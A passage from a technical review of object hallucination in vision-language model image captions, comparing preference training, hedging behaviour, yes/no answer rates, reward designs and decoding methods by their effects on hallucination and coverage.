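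Other self-improvement loops slow down in a similar way. *EACO* (2024) reports that the average benchmark score of LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B rose from 61.1 to 66.3 in the first round of preference training, then to 66.7 in the second and 66.9 in the third. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) found that vision-language models trained to judge other models' answers improved by an average of 10 percent in the first round and about 3 percent in each later one. Neither result measures coverage, but if later rounds change a model less, they probably affect its coverage less too.

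The judging experiment also shows that self-training doesn't have to level off for lack of data. As the judge improved, the share of examples that passed the filter and became training data grew from 19 percent at the start to 43 percent by round four. In a loop for image descriptions, a better judge might accept small objects that it had wrongly rejected before, which could help the model name them again. This is one possible explanation for the 13B model's partial recovery in OSCAR's second round, though the paper doesn't test it.

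More rounds can also make a model worse. In text-only experiments with Llama 3, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* tested a baseline in which the model judged its own answers. The model's win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 20.3 to 21.8 percent in the second round and fell to 16.9 percent in the third. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop.

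Coverage may also stop falling because the model has already stopped mentioning the doubtful objects. If it almost never writes "spoon", few of its candidate captions contain the word, so training does little to lower the word's probability further or to raise it again. Yu, Xu and colleagues point out that preference training mostly reweights responses the model already gives, so a response it almost never writes stays improbable even if it appears as the preferred one. A flat coverage score after round one could therefore mean that later rounds remove no more detail but don't restore what the first round removed.

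## Do aligned models also hedge more and say yes less often?

A model that is uncertain whether an image shows a tram can leave the tram out of its description. It can also use a vaguer word, such as "vehicle", which gives up detail to avoid an error, or write "possibly a tram", which keeps the detail and shows the reader that it may be wrong.

Hardly anyone has measured whether preference training makes models do either more often. There are good measurements of how often aligned models answer "yes" when asked whether an object is in the image, which is a related behaviour.

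### How metrics treat vague and doubtful words

CHAIR matches object names regardless of the words around them, so it counts a doubtful mention as a full mention. A general word may match none of its categories and so not affect the score. *ALOHa*, which uses a language model to find objects, handles both cases differently. The table shows what happens when a model is unsure about a bus.

| Wording | CHAIR, if there is no bus | Recall, if there is a bus | *ALOHa*, if there is no bus |
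|---|---|---|---|
| "a bus" | Hallucination | Named | Penalty |
| "possibly a bus" | Hallucination | Named | No penalty |
| "a vehicle" | No effect | Not named | Depends on similarity to objects that are there |
| No mention | No effect | Not named | No penalty |

*ALOHa* also accepts "a fork or knife" if either object is present, whereas CHAIR would count the absent one as a hallucination. If a reference caption mentions a white shirt, *ALOHa* penalises "purple shirt" but not "shirt". These rules score careful captions more fairly, but a model could avoid every penalty by writing "possibly" before each object.

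Adding "possibly" before the same objects would not change a CHAIR score, so such hedging can't explain why aligned models score better. Vaguer words could be part of the reason, and they would also lower recall. Some of the objects counted as missing from the aligned captions Lee measured may be mentioned in general terms, for example as "vehicles" instead of a car and a truck.

RLAIF-V's scoring rule allows a model to be vague or to hedge. A judge is less likely to reject "there is an animal" than "there is a yak", so the vague claim is safer. Yu and colleagues also leave opinions out of the claims, so the judge may never check "possibly a yak". If the claim is instead rewritten as "the animal is a yak", the hedge neither raises nor lowers the score.

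### Few measurements of hedging

None of the studies discussed so far counts hedging words before and after alignment training. Fazli and colleagues include non-committal responses in their definition of risk suppression, but they measure recall and coverage, not wording.

The captions that Zhou and colleagues printed for CSR contain hedges, but the hedging shows no trend across training rounds. For one photograph, LLaVA-1.5-13B described a "red tram or bus", "possibly in Europe", before any CSR training. After round one, it described a bus, "possibly a trolley". After round two, it read the name "Polperro Tram Co." on the vehicle and called the vehicle a bus without hedging. After round three, it called the vehicle both a truck and a bus. In the petting-zoo example, the captions described the animal as "possibly a yak" after round one, as a yak after round two, and as "like a yak or a bison"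 after round three.

Hedges would be easy to count. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) counts words from a fixed list in the responses of text-only models. A similar count for captions would have to allow for length and exclude phrases such as "they seem to be enjoying their time", which express doubt about a mood rather than an object.

Radiology offers a more precise method, since hedging is a normal part of describing medical images. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used a language model to extract only the phrases that expressed doubt about a particular finding. The researchers kept 42 phrases that each occurred more than ten times. They removed "difficult to assess" because it relates more to the image's limits than to uncertainty about the finding. The same approach could show which objects a captioning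 model hedges about, and whether those objects are more often hallucinated.

Without special training, models do not seem to hedge well. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that under default prompts, most text models' hedges matched their accuracy poorly. In an informal test with charts, *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) found that two models gave no sign of uncertainty by default. When asked to describe the charts for a blind person, both also left out significant information without saying so.

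### Training a model to mark its doubts

The clearest test of whether a model can mark doubtful objects in its image descriptions comes from an early paper, *HallE-Control*. It ran an object detector on COCO photographs and, in LLaVA's training captions, bracketed the objects that the detector had missed. After training on these captions, the original LLaVA-7B added brackets to its own captions. In captions for 100 images, 63.9 percent of the bracketed objects were hallucinated, compared with 17.1 percent of the others.

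The paper reports that CHAIRi fell from 25.3 to 14.0 percent, but it changed the definition of the score for this test. The published figures fit a definition that does not count false objects in brackets as errors. Counting them gives a rate of about 25 percent, so the model invented about as much as it had without the brackets. However, it bracketed nearly half of its false objects and only about 9 percent of its real ones, so a reader could use the brackets to tell which objects are more likely to be false.

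Later work on expressing uncertainty mostly concerns question answering. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a text model's confidence by sampling its answers repeatedly, then trains the model on answers hedged to match that confidence. The hedges do not change what the answers assert. A captioning model trained this way would mention a doubtful object with a hedge instead of leaving it out.

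In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to state their confidence in answers about objects. They added different amounts of noise to the relevant part of each image to teach the models to be less confident when an object was harder to see. After training, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, but the experiment did not cover free-form descriptions.

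Even if a model is well calibrated on average, a particular hedge may not reflect what it has described. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) had the newer Qwen3-VL-8B describe what it saw, reason about it and rate its confidence in each part from 0 to 10. The study then varied parts of this written account. The confidence ratings for vision barely changed in 64 to 73 percent of cases, and in 70 to 79 percent after calibration training. The ratings could still depend on the image, but they depended little on the model's account of it.

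### Saying yes less often

POPE, the set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a COCO photograph, measures caution more directly. Lee used 9,000 questions in three equal splits. The absent objects are random in the first split. In the second ("popular") they are common objects, and in the third ("adversarial") they are objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

Half of the questions concern objects that are present. If Y is the share of "yes" answers and A the accuracy, this gives

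$$\text{present objects confirmed} = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{absent objects confirmed} = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table applies these formulas to Lee's results on the random split. The last column shows how much recall each model lost in its captions of the first 500 COCO photographs.

| | Yes answers | Accuracy | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Caption recall lost |
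|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 40.6% | 88.4% | 79.0% | 2.2% | |
| RLAIF-V | 33.5% | 82.8% | 66.3% | 0.7% | 12.1 points |
| HA-DPO | 38.2% | 86.6% | 74.8% | 1.6% | 4.3 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 39.4% | 87.7% | 77.1% | 1.7% | 15.4 points |
| CSR | 40.4% | 88.4% | 78.8% | 2.0% | 14.5 points |

All four aligned models say yes less often than the base model, but only RLAIF-V does so by a wide margin. In the 3,000 questions, it says no to about 190 more objects that are present than the base model does, and wrongly says yes to only about 20 fewer that are absent. On the adversarial split, where absent objects are harder to reject, it wrongly says yes to about 90 fewer, but its accuracy still falls from 85.1 to 81.7 percent.

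Lee then tested whether the base model would do just as well if it said yes equally rarely. The base model normally answers "yes" when it gives that word a higher probability than "no". Lee added a constant c to the comparison, so that it answers "yes" only if

$$\log \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})} + c > 0$$

With c at −1, for example, the model answers "yes" only when "yes" is at least about 2.7 times as probable as "no". Lee used half of the images to choose the c that matched each aligned model's share of yes answers, then compared accuracy on the other half.

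The adjusted base model came within 0.8 points of every aligned model's accuracy on every split. It came within 0.2 points of RLAIF-V's, and the two models gave the same answer to about 97 percent of the questions. RLAIF-V's lower accuracy on POPE therefore comes almost entirely from saying yes less often. The results show no sign that it became better or worse at telling present objects from absent ones. This fits the earlier suggestion that its training taught it to use information the base model already had.

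The match does not show that training works by moving a threshold inside the model. It is also less informative for CSR, whose answers had hardly changed. And answering "no" to a question about a cup is not a hedge, because it denies that the cup is there, while a caption that doesn't mention the cup leaves that open.

A lower rate of yes answers doesn't explain the missing detail in captions either. CSR lost 14.5 points of caption recall, yet when asked, it still confirms almost as many real objects as the base model. HA-DPO answers yes less often than CSR but lost far less recall. CSR and CHAIR-DPO might confirm many of the objects missing from their captions if asked, but Lee did not match the questions to those objects.

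Whether saying yes less often improves a model's score depends on how often it already says yes. The original LLaVA-7B answered yes to 86.9 percent of the adversarial questions in the *HallE-Control* tests and was right only 57.1 percent of the time, so answering no more often would probably have helped it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, already says yes too rarely. The mix of questions also matters. Yu and colleagues found that RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 73.5 to 76.8 percent on AMBER's yes/no questions, which also cover attributes and relations. A higher score on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model answered yes.

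### When a hedge helps the reader

Blind readers have the most to gain from hedges because they can't check a description against the image. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, give examples of a model misreading a "6mg" dose as "8mg" and of one omitting the warning label on a medicine. Stating the wrong dose as fact or leaving out the warning is dangerous, and an expression of doubt would at least give the reader a reason to check some other way.

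Hedging can affect how readers judge a caption. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod and colleagues observed six blind or visually impaired people and found that they trusted automatic captions a lot. When a caption did not fit its context, they filled in details to reconcile the two. In an online experiment with 100 people, wording that emphasised the chance of error made readers more likely to conclude that the caption was wrong.

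Chen and colleagues tested a more specific way of showing doubt with 15 blind and low-vision people. Their system collected nine descriptions of each image, three from each of three models, and showed where they disagreed, for example that a chair was "red, pink, or magenta". Participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred seeing the variations. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, which helps only if they still trust the correct parts. A general warning that the model may be wrong would not help them identify those parts, because a long description mixes reliable and unreliable claims.

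A hedge can also make a doubtful object worth mentioning. As calculated earlier, naming an object with a 40 percent chance of being real is worthwhile only if the reader values a real object at least 1.5 times as much as they mind a false one. Suppose adding "possibly" keeps 80 percent of the benefit when the object is real but causes only 40 percent of the harm when it is not. The required ratio then falls to 0.75, so even a reader who minds a false object slightly more than they value a real one would want the hedged mention. These percentages are illustrative and would differ between readers, who vary widely in how much doubt they read into a given phrase.

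Hedging about an object that is almost certainly in the image only makes a correct statement less useful. If a model hedges everything, readers can't tell which objects to doubt. Leaving an object out is better than hedging when the object is both unlikely to be there and unimportant.

Hedging could help Lee's restoration method, because most of the sentences it adds, such as "There is also a handbag in the image", are wrong. "There may also be a handbag" would describe the evidence more accurately, although CHAIR would score both versions the same.

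## Can training reduce hallucination and keep correct detail?

Training tends to strip correct detail from descriptions when it penalises false objects without rewarding real ones. The obvious remedy is to reward coverage as well, and SARGO, which does this, made Qwen3-VL-4B hallucinate less while covering more. Other methods change which words training penalises, or how a trained model writes its captions. Several of these keep most or all of the coverage, but many need an outside source of information about what is in the image.

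### When naming an object pays

Suppose a caption earns g points for each different real object it names and loses c points for each false one:

$$R = g \cdot n_{\text{real}} - c \cdot n_{\text{false}}$$

If an object has a probability p of being in the image, naming it changes the expected reward by gp − c(1 − p). This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{g + c}$$

| Points for a real object | Penalty for a false one | Naming an object pays above |
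|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | Never |

The last row corresponds to RLAIF-V's score, which counts only rejected claims. Under the scores in the other three rows, a model that is 90 percent sure an image contains a spoon raises its expected score by naming it. The reward has to count each object only once, or the model could gain points by mentioning the same object again.

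F1 can also serve as a reward, and it has no weights to choose. As shown earlier, adding an object raises F1 when its probability of being real is more than half the current F1. That threshold never exceeds 50 percent, so F1 suits a reader who minds a false object no more than they value a real one. A more cautious reader would need a reward that penalizes false objects more heavily.

### Rewarding real objects

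Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP by reinforcement learning, with F1 as the reward. The model writes a caption, a program compares the objects in the caption with COCO's annotations, and training makes high-scoring captions more likely. Because a caption is scored only when it is complete, they also penalized the model at every token for departing from the original model's predictions. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a short series of vectors placed before the instruction.

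They also trained the model with 1 − CHAIRi as the reward, which does not measure coverage. The F1 column combines their precision and recall figures.

| Reward | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 72.1 |
| 1 − CHAIRi | 6.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% | 33.8 |
| F1 | 6.8% | 17.8% | 70.2% | 80.1 |

The two rewards led to almost the same hallucination rate, but the model trained on CHAIRi alone named only a fifth of the annotated objects. This difference is unusually direct evidence that the choice of reward can make a model omit objects, although each result comes from a single training run.

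With the F1 reward, InstructBLIP's CHAIRi fell by 20 points and its recall by about one. Stopping descriptions earlier is unlikely to achieve that. On Lee's early-stopping curve for LLaVA-1.5-7B, losing 1.5 points of recall lowers CHAIRi by only about 1.2 points. InstructBLIP's curve may differ, but probably not by enough to produce a similar result.

Captions also shrank from 110 to 81 tokens, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to removing redundant or invented details. The recall figure supports this explanation for COCO's 80 categories, but the reward gave no credit for real objects outside that list, such as mirrors and windows.

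Another version also rewarded similarity to captions written by people. CHAIRi stayed at 6.9 percent and the similarity scores rose. However, the paper doesn't report recall for this version or for the original LLaVA, whose CHAIRi fell from 22.5 to 7.7 percent with the F1 reward.

### Penalising only the wrong words

DPO compares whole responses, while Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, compare only the phrases that contain the error. They replace some phrases in a correct response with false ones, so "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress". Training makes "woman" and "black dress" less probable relative to "man" and "white shirt". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a loss over the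 whole response is a coarse and noisy signal that pulls the model away from its original state and damages its other abilities.

The pairs also do little to reward shorter or less detailed descriptions. Both versions have the same structure, and where one names a false object, the other names a real one instead of leaving the object out.

Compagnoni and colleagues list AMBER results for the trained model, HALVA. Its CHAIR score was 6.6 percent, down from 7.6 for the base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its Cover was 53.0 percent, up from 51.7. Stopping earlier can't explain an improvement in both, but the improvement is small. The share of responses with a hallucination fell from 35.0 to 32.2 percent, but scores for the base model itself differ by more than that between papers.

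In the same comparison, MFPO, another preference-training method, improves more on both measures, with a CHAIR score of 4.1 percent and a Cover of 55.7 percent. It would be worth testing on newer models, because mDPO maintained coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B but not on Qwen3-VL-4B.

Lee proposes keeping DPO but matching the preferred and rejected captions on recall, so that the preferred caption doesn't name fewer of the objects in the image. For example, both captions of a kitchen might name the person, the table and the oven, while only the rejected one adds a sink that isn't there. Matching would remove one incentive to omit objects, but it wouldn't reward naming more of them. Someone would also have to determine which objects are real before choosing the pairs. No one has yet reported testing this proposal on the models Lee studied.

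### Changing how the model uses the image

Researchers can also change a model's internal calculations while it writes, without retraining it. PAI, for example, strengthens attention to every part of the image. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual Attention Never Fades* that PAI raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's precision on COCO photographs from 84.7 to 90.6 percent but lowered recall from 79.5 to 72.4 percent. When they boosted attention everywhere, it moved around the image less, and the sentences within a caption became more alike. Later in a caption, attention also drifts to irrelevant parts of the image, and a general boost strengthens attention to those parts too.

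Their own method, SPARC, boosts only the parts of the image that have just become more relevant. Let a be the model's attention to image patch j at step i, and ã a running average of its earlier values. SPARC selects the patch if

$$\frac{a_{i,j} - \tilde{a}_{i-1,j}}{\tilde{a}_{i-1,j}} > \tau$$

For LLaVA-1.5, τ is 1.5, so a patch is selected only when attention to it exceeds 2.5 times its recent average. Each selection strengthens the patch's influence by 10 percent, and these increases accumulate over the caption. Precision rose to 87.7 percent and recall to 80.0 percent. The gain in recall is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of a loss. CHAIRs fell only from 54.0 to 51.5 percent, partly because the boost builds up gradually and does little to prevent errors near the start of the caption.

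Another approach, called steering, adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal values to reduce hallucination. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* found that VTI, an earlier steering method, shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions from 99 to 80 words. VTI narrowed the gap between the scores of the end-of-sequence token and the highest-scoring other token, which made the model stop sooner, much as Lee did deliberately.

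The paper's method, MESA, is designed to avoid this side effect. It trains a small change to the image input that affects the most probable words as blurring or masking the picture would, but leaves the model's other predictions mostly unchanged. MESA then steers the model in the opposite direction. With MESA, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi fell from 13.4 to 8.6 percent, and its recall fell from 77.7 to 75.8 percent. Qwen-VL's CHAIRi fell from 14.3 to 8.2 percent with no change in recall.

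MESA also left LLaVA-1.5's Cover on AMBER almost unchanged, at 50.4 percent with MESA and 50.9 percent without it. The model's precision and F1 scores improved, but those come from AMBER's yes/no questions and don't measure how complete the captions are.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning Attention Distribution to Information Flow for Hallucination Mitigation* that much of the image information moves into the model's representations of the text as it passes through the layers. Their method, SEVI, therefore shifts attention towards the text tokens that seem to hold the most important information. It has two modes, Focused and Balanced. The Focused mode starts this shift in an earlier layer and makes it stronger.

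| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRi | Recall | AMBER CHAIR | Cover | AMBER responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.4% | 72.6% | 11.6% | 49.7% | 47.7% |
| Balanced | 9.0% | 68.3% | 5.6% | 48.6% | 27.6% |
| Focused | 5.5% | 56.9% | 6.1% | 42.3% | 20.2% |

On AMBER, the Focused mode covered less than the Balanced mode and made slightly more errors per object. A smaller share of its responses contained errors, but that share falls when a model names fewer objects. Focused also had a better Cog score (0.8 against 1.7), which counts only the hallucinations that annotators expected. On DetailCaps, which combines F1 scores for objects, attributes and relations, Focused scored 58.0, against 53.7 for Balanced and 52.6 for the base model, so a sparse caption can evidently still match a reference description well.

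### Letting the user set the balance

Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, let the user choose how much coverage matters for each caption. Their method, MRGD, has the model write up to 30 candidates for the next sentence, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats the process. The score is

$$s = w \cdot r_{\text{hal}} + (1 - w) \cdot r_{\text{rec}}$$

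Here r_hal comes from a separate model trained on preference pairs to recognise hallucination. The other term, r_rec, estimates recall by comparing the caption with a list from an object detector. The user sets w between 0 and 1.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIRi | Recall | AMBER CHAIR | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.1% | 81.3% | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% |
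| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 6.5% | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 14.8% | 64.3% |

At w = 0.25, MRGD halved CHAIRi on COCO without losing recall. On AMBER, it raised Cover by more than 14 points while making fewer errors per object. But the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination rose from 31.8 to 37.7 percent at this setting, probably because the captions named more objects.

The same recall weight can have different effects on different images. The detector found an average of 21.4 objects per COCO photograph and 9.9 per AMBER image, so naming one more detected object adds about half as much to the recall score on COCO as on AMBER. A user therefore has to give recall more weight on COCO to get the same effect.

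The choice of detector also affects which details are kept. At w = 0.5, replacing the detector with DETR raised recall on COCO from 78.6 to 82.0 percent but lowered Cover on AMBER from 60.8 to 53.5 percent. This may be because DETR is usually trained on COCO's categories and few of the other things that AMBER counts.

MRGD is much slower than greedy decoding. On the test hardware, a caption took 14.8 seconds with 30 candidates per sentence, compared with 1.4 seconds for greedy decoding. With ten candidates, a caption took 6.8 seconds, and MRGD still reduced CHAIRi to 5.8 percent at w = 1.

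### Which methods beat stopping earlier?

Stopping earlier can't match a method that lowers hallucination without losing coverage. If a method also lowers recall, Lee's early-stopping curve gives a rough comparison. The table uses linear interpolation between the points Lee reports for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO to estimate how much stopping earlier would lower CHAIRi for the same loss of recall.

| Method on LLaVA-1.5 | Change in recall | Fall in CHAIRi | Fall expected from stopping earlier |
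|---|---|---|---|
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | +0.3 | 7.4 | 0 |
| SPARC | +0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| MRGD, w = 1 | −5.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| MESA | −1.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| SEVI, Balanced | −4.3 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| PAI | −7.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| VTI | −2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

MRGD, SPARC and MESA probably improve the trade-off between reducing hallucination and keeping correct detail, rather than just moving along it. PAI does about as well as stopping the description earlier, and VTI does slightly worse. The papers' base models differ in recall by almost nine points, so differences of about a point mean little.

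SEVI's advantage seems to come mostly from CICD, a component borrowed from earlier work. CICD subtracts predictions the model would also make for a different image. Alone, it lowered CHAIRi from 16.4 to 11.7 percent and raised recall from 72.6 to 75.0 percent. Adding the Balanced attention shift lowered CHAIRi by another 2.7 points but also lowered recall by 6.7 points. On Lee's curve, the same loss of recall would lower CHAIRi by about 4.7 points, so the attention shift may do no better than stopping earlier.

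Some of these methods also work on models newer than LLaVA-1.5, though none of those below is current:

| Model | Method | CHAIRi | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.8% → 4.8% | 71.5% → 71.5% |
| SmolVLM-2-2.2B | MRGD, w = 0.5 | 6.1% → 5.0% | 70.2% → 69.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SEVI, Balanced | 8.3% → 5.3% | 53.1% → 54.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | SEVI, Focused | 8.3% → 7.0% | 53.1% → 41.9% |
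| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEVI, Balanced | 9.3% → 7.0% | 56.0% → 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEVI, Focused | 9.3% → 7.1% | 56.0% → 39.2% |

MRGD improves CHAIRi less on these models than on LLaVA-1.5, partly because these models hallucinate less to begin with. It also raised their Cover on AMBER by 2.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision and 4.1 for SmolVLM-2. The Focused mode looks much worse on the Qwen models, where it loses 11 to 17 points of recall and hallucinates no less per object than the Balanced mode.

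Jung and colleagues report that SPARC improved caption quality on Qwen2-VL, with a score of 79.7 compared with 78.3. However, that score measures overall agreement with a reference caption, not coverage and accuracy separately.

### Why self-alignment is harder

Nguyen and colleagues say their results show that vision-language models can correct themselves from automatic feedback. But their main reward uses object annotations made by people, and MRGD relies on a detector. A model that judges only its own captions has neither, so it must determine which object mentions to reward without them.

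If LLaVA-1.5-7B judged the captions, its mistakes would change how likely an object must be to be worth naming. In Lee's yes/no test with randomly chosen absent objects, the model confirmed 79.0 percent of present objects and 2.2 percent of absent ones. Suppose a caption gains one point for each object the model confirms and loses one for each object it rejects. On average, naming a present object then adds 0.58 points, and naming an absent one subtracts 0.96. Naming an object therefore raises the expected score only if the object is more than 62 percent likely to be present, compared with 50 percent under a perfect judge.

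The incentive is worse for objects that are hard to see. If the model confirms a small spoon only half the time when it is there, the average reward for a correct mention is zero, so mentioning a spoon the model is unsure about never raises the expected reward. Giving more points for confirmed objects would lower the threshold, but would also increase the reward for objects the model wrongly confirms.

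A reward for recall also needs a list of everything the caption should mention. If the model writes that list and misses the spoon, a caption without the spoon can still get full marks. If the list includes a chair that isn't in the image, captions that repeat the mistake score higher. Combining the objects from several captions would give a longer list with more errors. In Lee's comparisons, about 60 percent of the objects that only the base model named were false.

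The model may have better information about an image than its answers contain. PatchGate raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage using evidence from inside the model, without an outside detector. Ko and colleagues used this evidence only while generating captions, but it might also work as a coverage reward in training. SPARC or MESA could also generate the candidate captions for training, since neither needs a detector or object annotations. The model would then learn from captions that already contain more correct detail, even without a way to measure their coverage.
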